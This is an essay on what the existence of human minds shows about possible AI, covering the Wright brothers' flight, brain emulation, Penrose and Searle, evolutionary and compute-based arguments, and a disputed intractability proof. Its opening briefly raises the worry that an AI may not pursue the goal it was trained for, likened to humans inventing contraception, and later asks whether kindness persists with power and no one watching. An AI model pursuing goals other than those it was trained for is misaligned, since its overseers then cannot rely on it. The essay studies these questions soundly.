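# What existence proofs from human minds can and cannot establish about AI

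## What the argument says and how strong a conclusion it can carry

Humans hold conversations, learn new trades, care for strangers and sometimes accept correction. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often treat such facts as evidence that some AI can do the same. This is an existence argument. People use it to answer doubts that a machine could have common sense or decent values. They also use it to warn that an AI may not pursue the goal it was trained for, since evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception.

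Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a short version in an interview with his colleague James Manyika. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss what would count as artificial general intelligence, and Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He takes the mind as his yardstick because the human brain is "the only existence proof" so far known that general intelligence is possible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reasons in the same way from how little practice people need to learn a skill. With its premises written out, the argument runs:

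1. Humans do X.
2. They do X by a physical process.
3. An artefact could carry out a process that suffices for X.
4. So some artificial system can do X.

The conclusion follows from the third line alone, and the first two make the third believable. If humans do X, some process suffices for X, and if that process is physical, nothing supernatural prevents a machine from carrying it out. Hassabis adds another reason, his view that the brain is a biological approximation to a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The third line requires only that some process suffices, and that process may be quite unlike the one in the brain. "Can" in the last line means that such a system could exist, even if nobody ever builds one.

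### Existence without a recipe

Anything that exists is possible, so a single instance proves possibility, however many attempts elsewhere have failed. This makes the existence argument strong, but it also explains why the argument often leaves open what people want to know next, such as how to produce another instance. Mathematicians have long had the same difficulty, because they can sometimes prove that something exists without being able to produce it.

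A well-worn example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, concerns irrational numbers, the numbers that no ratio of whole numbers equals. Are there two irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* raised to the power *b* is rational? Take √2, which is irrational, and consider √2 raised to the power √2. Suppose first that the result is rational. Then *a* = *b* = √2 is the pair we wanted. Suppose instead that it is irrational. Then let *a* be that result and let *b* be √2, and

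(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2,

which is rational. Either way a pair exists, but the proof leaves open which pair it is. For that reason, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains, mathematicians call it non-constructive. A constructive proof names the numbers: *a* = √2 and *b* = log₂9 give exactly 3.

The human example is partly constructive and partly non-constructive. A person who does X is a constructive proof that some *physical* system does X. The argument that some *artificial* system does X is non-constructive, because the person does not show how to build one. Engineers can study the person, though, and this may narrow the search. Something similar happened in algebra. In the 1890s, David Hilbert proved that polynomials with a certain property must exist, but his proof did not produce them. In 1926, Grete Hermann proved a limit on how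 complicated they need to be, which reduced finding them to solving a finite set of linear equations.

### Five conclusions that people draw

People who cite the human example usually go beyond the claim that such a system could exist and draw conclusions about what engineers will achieve, or about what will happen if nobody interferes. Five of these conclusions need separate names, and each has a counterpart in the history of flight.

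| Claim | What it asserts about AI | Its counterpart for flight around 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some artificial system that does X could exist. | Some machine heavier than air could fly. |
| Findability | Engineers can find such a system with the time, data and computing power they will have. | Inventors can build one with the engines, materials and money they will have. |
| Method | A particular method, such as today's training, will produce X. | A particular method, such as flapping, will produce flight. |
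| Default | X will appear unless someone takes steps to prevent it. | A machine with wings and enough power will fly under control unless someone spoils it. |
| Range | X will persist in systems far more capable or powerful than humans. | Flight will persist in machines far heavier than any bird. |

The claims are ordered only roughly by how much evidence each one needs. In particular, the range claim does not presuppose the default claim. Someone may think that a trait would never appear by default, but would last in very powerful systems once engineers had worked hard to build it in.

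### What birds showed before 1903

Wilbur Wright gave the existence argument for flight in sworn testimony in 1909, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. He recalled that people in 1899 used human flight as their standard example of the impossible. He and his brother Orville came to doubt that it was impossible because insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, with "the most dissimilar body structures", were flying every day. The dissimilarity strengthens the argument. Since beetles and bats both fly, flight does not depend on feathers or on any one kind of tissue, which makes it easier to believe that canvas and spruce might work too. Hassabis's case is weaker here, as he concedes with the word "only", because all human brains share one basic architecture.

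Birds, bats and beetles proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Even the astronomer Simon Newcomb, a famous sceptic, accepted in *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901) that a model bird would fly if it were no heavier than the original and its wings moved in the same way. But he denied that a machine could carry a man.

The birds were no evidence of findability, since they had been flying throughout the years in which one inventor after another failed. *The Early History of the Airplane*, by Wilbur and Orville Wright, lists some of these failures: Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, Clément Ader's machine failed at the expense of the French government, and the glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in their experiments. Wilbur nevertheless told the Smithsonian Institution in May 1899, in a letter that the museum page *Information, Please*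 reproduces, that human flight was "possible and practicable". The claim that it was practicable needed evidence other than the birds, and the brothers gathered it by measurement over the next few years. They calculated from their 1901 glides that a six-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough to carry a man, and they knew that engineers had already built motors with half that weight per horsepower. Together, these facts were good evidence of findability.

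Failed attempts were no better a guide than birds to whether people could build a flying machine. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine had failed on launch, Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle and suggested, in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, that it might be a problem "with which men can never cope". The Wrights flew eight weeks later. Even before then the comparison was poor, because mathematicians had proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, whereas birds showed that flight was possible.

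The claim about method fared worst. A person watching a bird sees flapping, but the Wrights built nothing that flapped. Wilbur thought flapping was a very small part of what a bird has to attend to. The larger part was balance, which the bird has learned so thoroughly that we don't notice it and come to appreciate it only "when we try to imitate it." In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to the engineer who became the brothers' adviser, he wrote that people had a better chance of matching a bird's skill than of building a machine as perfect as its body. He took one device from buzzards. When a gust tipped a buzzard sideways, it seemed to recover by twisting its wing tips in opposite directions, so he proposed to build a glider whose wings would twist the same way.

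They copied almost nothing else from birds. They fixed the wings to the frame and got their thrust from an engine and propellers. They designed the propellers from their own tables of air pressure, because they had found the published tables unreliable, and got about a third more useful work out of them than Maxim or Langley had. Their first gliders had no tail. Twisting the wings then caused a problem that watching buzzards had not revealed. In free flight, the wing set at the steeper angle slowed down and sank, and the machine turned the wrong way. They solved this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twist.

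Even the one borrowing is in some doubt. Orville later said that he could think of nothing original they had learned from birds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* (1989) quotes him comparing the attempt to "learning the secret of magic from a magician", because one sees the trick only after one knows it. The brothers had also read descriptions of birds' wings, and Wilbur thought of the practical mechanism while idly twisting a cardboard box that had held an inner tube. The National Park Service's *The Road to the First Flight* credits both the birds and the box. That seems the fairest reading, since Wilbur described the buzzards in some detail in a letter of 1900, years before the patent lawsuits. Other builders soon got the same effect with ailerons, small hinged surfaces on a rigid wing, so later aircraft kept the function of the buzzard's wing movement but not the mechanism.

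Wings and enough power did not guarantee control either, though birds might suggest otherwise because they stay level without visible effort. In 1893 an 8,000-pound machine lifted itself off the ground, but it was wrecked because its operators could not balance or steer it. In 1904, a year after their first powered flights, the Wrights found that their aeroplane would sometimes roll over in a turn whatever the pilot did.

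Newcomb's best argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so a larger machine has less wing for each pound it must lift. Flying animals seemed to fit this pattern, since the largest, the condor, was much lighter than a man and reputedly flew poorly after a large meal. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. His arithmetic was correct, and he was right that the existence of birds proved nothing about heavier loads. His mistake was to treat the absence of heavier flying animals as evidence that heavier machines could not fly. A heavy machine can make up for relatively small wings by flying faster, and the aeroplane of 1903 weighed some 750 pounds with its pilot. Its longest flight that December covered 852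 feet in 59 seconds.

The Wrights had a better way of thinking about size. Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by swinging his body, and the brothers rejected this because a pilot's weight and reach are fixed while the forces that upset a machine grow with its wings and with the wind. Twisted wings draw their correcting force from the same wind, so the correction grows with the disturbance, and they judged that the method could expand almost without limit. Their reasoning supports a range claim because it starts from the mechanism and examines how each part changes with scale, whereas observing more buzzards would have added no support.

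### The same gaps in machine learning

DeepMind's first success followed a similar course. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls trying to get a program to play Pong, the 1970s video game in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. The program received only the screen's roughly 20,000 pixels and had to work out from them where the ball was. For some months it lost every game 21 to nil, and with a couple of million dollars running out, Hassabis wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and after a while it was winning games. Human players had already shown that Pong can be played by looking at a screen, but their example didn't help Hassabis judge whether the company was too early.

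The method was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which actions that earn reward become more likely. The reward function is the rule that defines what counts as reward, and in a game it can simply be the score. Brains have something comparable that makes sugar pleasant and burns painful. Much of the debate about human and machine values depends on how far this comparison holds.

Most of the current debate is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, piece by piece. Developers then adjust it to act as an assistant or carry out tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. When people say that "today's training" will or will not produce some human trait, they usually mean this whole process. Hassabis is certain that artificial general intelligence is possible and expects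 large language models to be part of any such system, but he calls it an open empirical question whether making them larger will be enough.

A method that works in people may not work in a machine, because two learners can draw different lessons from the same data. Shown the numbers 2, 4, 8, one learner continues with 16 because it expects doubling, while another continues with 14 because it expects the gaps to grow by two each time. Both answers fit the data equally well. What a learner favours before it sees any data is called its inductive bias, and this determines how it will generalize to cases unlike those it learned from. Evolution shaped the inductive bias that a child brings to its upbringing. Anyone who says that an AI given the same upbringing would turn out the same is assuming that the AI brings a similar bias.

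### Neither an analogy nor a base rate

An existence argument is easily confused with an argument from analogy, because both start with humans and end with machines. An argument from analogy concludes that what is true of humans is probably true of an AI because the two are alike in the respects that matter, so every relevant difference weakens it. An existence argument requires only that a machine can carry out some process sufficient for the ability, just as an aeroplane can fly without being much like a bird. The common reply that "AI is nothing like a brain" is therefore a good objection to an argument from analogy but usually a poor one to an existence argument. However, anyone who moves from "humans do X, so an AI could" to "so the AI we are building probably will" has switched to an argument from analogy, and then needs to show that the AI resembles humans in the relevant respects.

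A base rate, by contrast, is the share of cases in a class that turned out a certain way, and estimating one takes many cases. Newcomb objected to a bad base-rate argument, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He replied that the wonders of the nineteenth century were mostly things nobody had been looking for, and that problems people had pursued for centuries tended to stay unsolved. This is a fair criticism of careless optimism, but it is also a base-rate argument, with a class chosen to suit his conclusion. It leaves out that animals could already fly, the one fact that set flight apart from the other long-sought wonders.

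A base rate requires a class of cases to count, and for minds there is hardly any such class. The share of people who return a lost wallet is a base rate for people, but it doesn't estimate the share of possible artificial minds that would return one. Anyone who infers the second figure from the first is arguing by analogy, and has to show that artificial minds are similar to people in the relevant ways.

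### What exactly do humans do?

For many values of X, the first premise is the least precise, even though it looks the safest. "Birds soar" is true, but Wilbur Wright wrote in his notebook in 1900 that no bird soars in a calm. An inventor who ignored that condition would have tried to build a machine that stays up in still air without power, which no bird had shown to be possible.

"Humans are kind" has the same fault and more possible meanings. It may mean that some people have at some time helped a stranger at a cost to themselves, which is certainly true but proves little. It may mean that most people are considerate towards neighbours who can return the favour. Or it may mean that a person would stay kind with great power over others and nobody watching. An existence argument can show that a trait is possible only to the degree that some actual human has it. To show that reliable kindness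 under temptation is possible, one needs an example of a person who was reliably kind under temptation. One well-attested example is enough for the possibility claim, even though the average person would not qualify. But it gives almost no support to the default claim, which depends on what everyone else is like.

Humans are robust only to a degree. A driver who has never seen snow will usually manage in it, but the same driver may fall asleep at the wheel after twenty hours awake. An error rate that is tolerable in one person can also be intolerable in a machine that does the work of many. Someone who makes a serious mistake once in ten thousand decisions is a careful worker, but a system with the same error rate would make a thousand serious mistakes a day if it made ten million decisions a day. If a job requires better than human reliability, the human example does not show that such reliability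 is possible.

Hassabis's definition of general intelligence contains a subtler slip. He wants a system that matches everything the brain's architecture is known to have done, and he cites the great artists, scientists and philosophers. But those achievements came from different people, and no one person has managed all of them. History shows that the same architecture can produce an Einstein or a Leonardo, depending on the person's life, but not that a single trained system could have all their abilities at once. Such a system may well be possible, and computers' advantages in memory and speed make it plausible, but that is a separate argument from the existence proof that human minds provide.

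## Whether something a brain does can be built, and whether it can be found

The existence argument rests on its third premise, that an artefact could carry out some process sufficient for X. Alan Turing gave the classic defence of this premise in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His argument that a machine could do well relied on the universality of digital computers: with enough memory and time, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves by definite steps among a finite number of states. He admitted that the nervous system is not such a machine, because a small error in the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference later. But he thought the interrogator could not use this difference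 to tell the person from the machine. For example, an analogue machine asked for the value of π gives slightly different answers on different occasions, and a digital computer can imitate it well enough by choosing at random among values close to 3.14.

### Emulating a brain

Sixty years later the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote out what he calls the emulation argument:

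1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" in a modest sense, to mean a system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of other bodily organs do. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, and the defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

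The second premise claims both that a brain can be emulated and that we will find a way to do it, and the evidence for the two claims differs. For the first, Chalmers relies on the principle that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. That principle doesn't show that such a simulation is practical. Each particle added to a quantum system can double the work of simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer, so nobody is going to emulate a brain particle by particle. A practical emulation needs a coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, that leaves out most of the physics but preserves the behaviour. Chalmers expects science to find one because it keeps advancing and he sees no limit to its progress. He may well be right, but his evidence is the record of science, and the existence of brains adds nothing to it.

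The human example applies more fully to an emulation than to any other artefact, because an emulation would do X by the same process people use. It would also have their faults, so a copy of someone who loses patience when tired would do the same. A language model has a different structure and history, so the emulation argument is no reason to expect X from it.

### What Penrose's and Searle's objections would block

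The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer program could do everything a mathematician does. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a true statement of arithmetic that those rules cannot prove. Penrose supposes that some algorithm, F, captures all the reasoning by which mathematicians establish their results, and that mathematicians know this and know F to be sound. They could then see that F's Gödel statement is true, but F cannot prove it, so F does not capture all their reasoning. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation, and he looks for its source in quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

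The argument's weak point is its assumption that mathematicians know F to be sound. Mathematicians make mistakes, and if an algorithm underlies their reasoning, it may be too complicated for them to recognise as their own, let alone show to be sound. Turing answered an earlier version of the argument in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of them.

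Even if Penrose is right, the possibility claim survives. As Chalmers observes, Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system that exploits certain quantum processes, and this gives no reason to deny that engineers could build an artefact that exploits them too. The method claim that would fail is very broad, since all of today's AI runs on ordinary chips. But it would fail only for abilities that need the non-computable ingredient, so a proof that no program has a mathematician's insight would leave open whether a program can drive a lorry.

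Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, in the same way. Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by following rules for symbols, but he allowed that it may work by lower-level mechanical processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. The later history of AI has supported both men, since rule-following programs disappointed and large language models are networks of simple connected units.

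John Searle's 1980 objection concerns understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book that tells them which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. The rules are good enough that Chinese speakers outside take the replies for a native speaker's. By following the rules, the person runs a program but still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rules, and so become the whole system, without learning a word of Chinese.

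Searle grants that a program could answer questions in Chinese, so his argument is no objection if X is only that behaviour. If X is "understands Chinese", his argument blocks the inference from running the right program to having X. He thought an artefact not made of flesh could still understand if it had the brain's causal powers, whatever those turn out to be. Chalmers disagrees with Searle about programs but avoids the dispute by defining intelligence through behaviour, on the grounds that machines which act superintelligently will transform the world whether or not they have minds. That is reasonable for most purposes, but the wording of X then matters, because Searle's argument applies to "cares about people" and not to "behaves considerately".

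Only one objection on Chalmers's list challenges the possibility claim itself. If something non-physical in the mind affects what people do, the second premise of the existence argument is false, and an artefact may be unable to supply the non-physical element. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. He finds little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour, though he does not consider the question entirely settled.

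A system can be possible in principle and still be impossible to build. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could have typed so far. He used it to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. The table of replies exists as a mathematical object and would pass Turing's test, but nobody could ever build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 different strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The brain is much better evidence, because it holds conversations with about 1.4 kilograms of matter and 20 watts of power. It shows that a compact, low-power system can do X, so intelligence doesn't need astronomical resources to run. It doesn't show how much searching it takes to find such a system.

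### Evolution as a measure of difficulty

Turing also suggested a way to search, which was to build a simple "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. An experimenter would decide which changes to keep. He compared this with evolution and hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter can use intelligence, while natural selection depends only on survival. Chalmers uses the same comparison in his other argument for human-level AI. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight; if evolution could do that, we can probably do it too, before long; so, absent defeaters, there will be AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued along these lines since the 1970s, using flying animals as a precedent.

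Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find two arguments here. One is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers, which depends on how much computing that would take. The other uses evolution only as a measure of how difficult the problem is, and leaves the engineers free to solve it however they like:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
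3. If it is not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first step and are willing to grant the last. They say the third needs evidence about the skill of engineers, which has to come from outside the argument. Some such evidence exists. Evolution was not directed at intelligence and often selected against it, since a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Much of it went into developing immune systems and cell chemistry, which engineers building electrically powered machines can ignore. This suggests that engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did, but not how much more efficiently.

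The problem with the second step is that every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. This is true if human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. It is also true if it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000, as long as the universe is large enough to contain a civilisation at all. The observation therefore seems to be no evidence about which is the case. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

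Moravec's comparison with flight is less apt than it looks, because flight doesn't have this difficulty. Humans would presumably exist whether or not bats had evolved flight. Insects, birds and bats evolved it independently, which is fair evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence evolved once, in our own species, and we were certain to observe that however hard it was to evolve.

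### A worked example with a thousand planets

How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on how you should reason from your own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

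Suppose a universe has 1,000 planets with life, and two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves initially seem equally likely. Under the Easy hypothesis, it evolves on 500 of those planets, and under the Hard hypothesis, it evolves on one. Each civilisation has the same number of members, and you know only that you belong to one of them.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligent life | 500 | 1 |
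| Probability at the outset | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-indication | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Under self-sampling, both hypotheses give a probability of 1 that a randomly chosen intelligent being finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, so their probabilities don't change. Under self-indication, you multiply each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers in your situation if it is true, which gives odds of 500 to 1, or a probability of about 99.8%.

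Self-indication therefore saves the evolutionary argument, but with suspiciously little evidence. If the hard hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000, self-indication would favour easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable. It also implies that anyone who gives some small probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it. Because self-indication settles questions of biology and cosmology before anyone has examined the evidence, it is a poor basis for a forecast about engineering, and the self-sampling result seems safer to plan with.

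### Evidence that the selection effect leaves alone

Under self-sampling, the fossil record can still provide evidence, except for facts that every observer was bound to find. Observers must have ancestors with nervous systems, but they could exist on a planet without tool-using crows. To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose that animals outside the observers' own line of descent learn to use tools on 90% of inhabited planets if Easy is true and on 9% if Hard is true. Seeing a crow bend a wire into a hook would then multiply the odds on Easy by ten, raising its probability from 50% to about 91%.

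Shulman and Bostrom collect several real cases of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Its descendants include octopuses, crows and elephants, which independently evolved good memories and some use of tools. Evolving fairly clever animals from simple nervous systems is therefore probably not very hard. But all these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so the steps leading to the common ancestor may have required enormous luck. None of them reached human-level intelligence, so the steps from a crow's intelligence to a human's may have required enormous luck too. An octopus brain may also work in a way that could never evolve into anything like a human one.

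Timing offers another clue, and here a little mathematics helps. Suppose that intelligence required *n* hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then proportional to *t*^*n*. Among the lucky planets that finish before their habitable period *T* runs out, the share that have finished by time *t* is

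(*t*/*T*)^*n*.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of the lucky planets would finish as early as we did. Shulman and Bostrom cite this figure from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred steps, the share would be about one in five billion, so it is very unlikely that evolution needed hundreds of them. The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

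This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. Hanson compares it to burglars who must each open several locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years opens about as quickly as one that would normally take ten hours. The physicist Brandon Carter went further and argued that the timing is evidence against intelligence evolving easily. If intelligence usually took much less time than the Earth has had, we should not expect to be the first civilisation here so late. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, we should expect roughly what we see.

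Shulman and Bostrom judge that the evolutionary argument keeps perhaps moderate support under self-sampling. The argument may be slightly stronger for AI. A hard step in the origin of life or of complex cells would make civilisations rare without making machine intelligence difficult, since engineers need neither. The steps that matter to engineers are those in the design of brains, and the crows and octopuses are evidence about most of these.

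### Counting operations

The other version of the evolutionary argument, in which engineers rerun evolution on computers, depends on an estimate of how much computing that would take. People usually measure this in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, considers four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match human performance. Joseph Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough, given the right software. One of his methods, which counts the signals between neurons and allows for learning, gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17. A single high-end AI chip of 2022 could already do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so if Carlsmith is right, hardware that could run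 a mind has been on sale for years, without the software it would need.

To find software by learning, one might need as much computation as a person gets through in growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations.

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used this lifetime figure in a 2020 draft report that forecast when training a transformative AI would become affordable. She also estimated that evolution as a whole took about 10^41 operations, by adding up the activity of all animals' nervous systems over roughly a billion years. Her estimates for training a neural network about as large as the brain fell between these two figures. They started at around 10^30 operations and rose with the time the network takes to get feedback on its performance.

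Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate for evolution eight years earlier. They assumed that 10^25 neurons were alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. At 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take 10^37 operations per second. Allowing for cruder and finer models of a neuron, they give a range from 10^31 to 10^44, although the figures they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and a century of improvement at the historical rate would multiply that by only about 10^15. They thought that cleverer search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that nobody could say which, and they doubted that this version of the argument could succeed.

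These numbers can be compared with those for the models of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how the company tracks the progress of its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and he guesses about 3 × 10^26 for those.

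| What the estimate covers | Total operations |
|---|---|
| A human life to the age of 32, at Carlsmith's 10^15 per second | 10^24 |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 |
| Training a network about as large as the brain (Cotra) | 10^30 and up |
| All of evolution since early nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Simulating evolution (Shulman and Bostrom, one-year run) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

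A model that took 10^26 operations used a hundred lifetimes' worth of computation at the central estimate, and between one and ten thousand lifetimes' worth across the range from 10^13 to 10^17. It used about a million-billionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Building today's models therefore showed that engineers could find a way to produce the abilities those models have without anything like a rerun of evolution. Whether engineers can find a way to produce the abilities that models still lack remains open, because we can't tell from the table whether a missing ability needs ten times more computation or a different method.

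Passing the lifetime figure also means little in itself. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, a third of a lifetime by this reckoning, but the result had nothing like a third of an adult's ability. The models of 2026 are much better than GPT-3, and extra computation is only part of the reason. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. An operation count measures the length of a search but not its efficiency. It also leaves out where the search began, since evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain and the lifetime figure doesn't include that. The amount of data each kind of learner needs is a separate comparison, in which machines do worse.

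### A proof that the search is hopeless?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking can be understood as computation but deny that anyone could find the program by learning from data. They announce a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI system built in the short run is at best a decoy. If the proof works, pointing to human minds will not answer it, because van Rooij and colleagues already accept that such a program is possible.

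They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* the set of those that suit situation *s*, the program *A* must satisfy

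Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the size of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, for example, random choice succeeds 5% of the time and Dr Ingenia must do a little better than that. She need not succeed on every attempt either, only with a probability that does not shrink too fast. The bar looks very low, which is what makes the result striking: the "Ingenia theorem" states that no efficient method can clear it.

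The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a source of examples, each a string of bits *x* with a single bit *y* attached, and promises that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. You could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it doesn't, no such predictor exists. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Complexity theorists have good reason to think that nobody can do that, so she cannot have such a method.

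Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues goes wrong by using *D* in two senses. When they describe the task, *D* is the distribution of situations and behaviours that one would observe in humans, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. The reduction needs this second meaning because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance may come from anywhere. But a method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on examples from a contrived source, which would make it useless for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have more or less known since the 1980s.

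Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be flawed by applying it to a different task. The mathematics is not specific to humans, so one can replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them. Machines learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. Human behaviour is highly structured, as photographs are. A record of chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. A hard general problem often has easy special cases, and van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

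It is hard to see how the original proof could survive this objection.

The paper comes closest to an answer where it stresses that a computer must be able to sample from *D* efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes far too few distributions. It admits, for example, distributions in which a cryptographic function scrambles every answer, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything of the kind. There appears to be no fuller published reply to him, and later papers that argue along similar lines cite the theorem as established.

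One way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out encryption algorithms with pen and paper, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. But Guerzhoy points out that hiding the key makes the problem unnatural, and that including people's intermediate steps in the data might make the problem easy. A more general repair would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

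It would also have to account for inductive bias. No learner does well on every possible problem, but one whose biases suit a particular problem may solve it quickly. The first networks to do well on ImageNet learned quickly because their design suited images. Children, whose brains evolution has prepared for the task, come to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades, so suitable biases exist in at least one kind of learner. Neither the example of children nor the theorem can show whether engineers can find biases that serve a machine as well, and Guerzhoy allows that we may never find them.

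## Copying what people do without the machinery behind it

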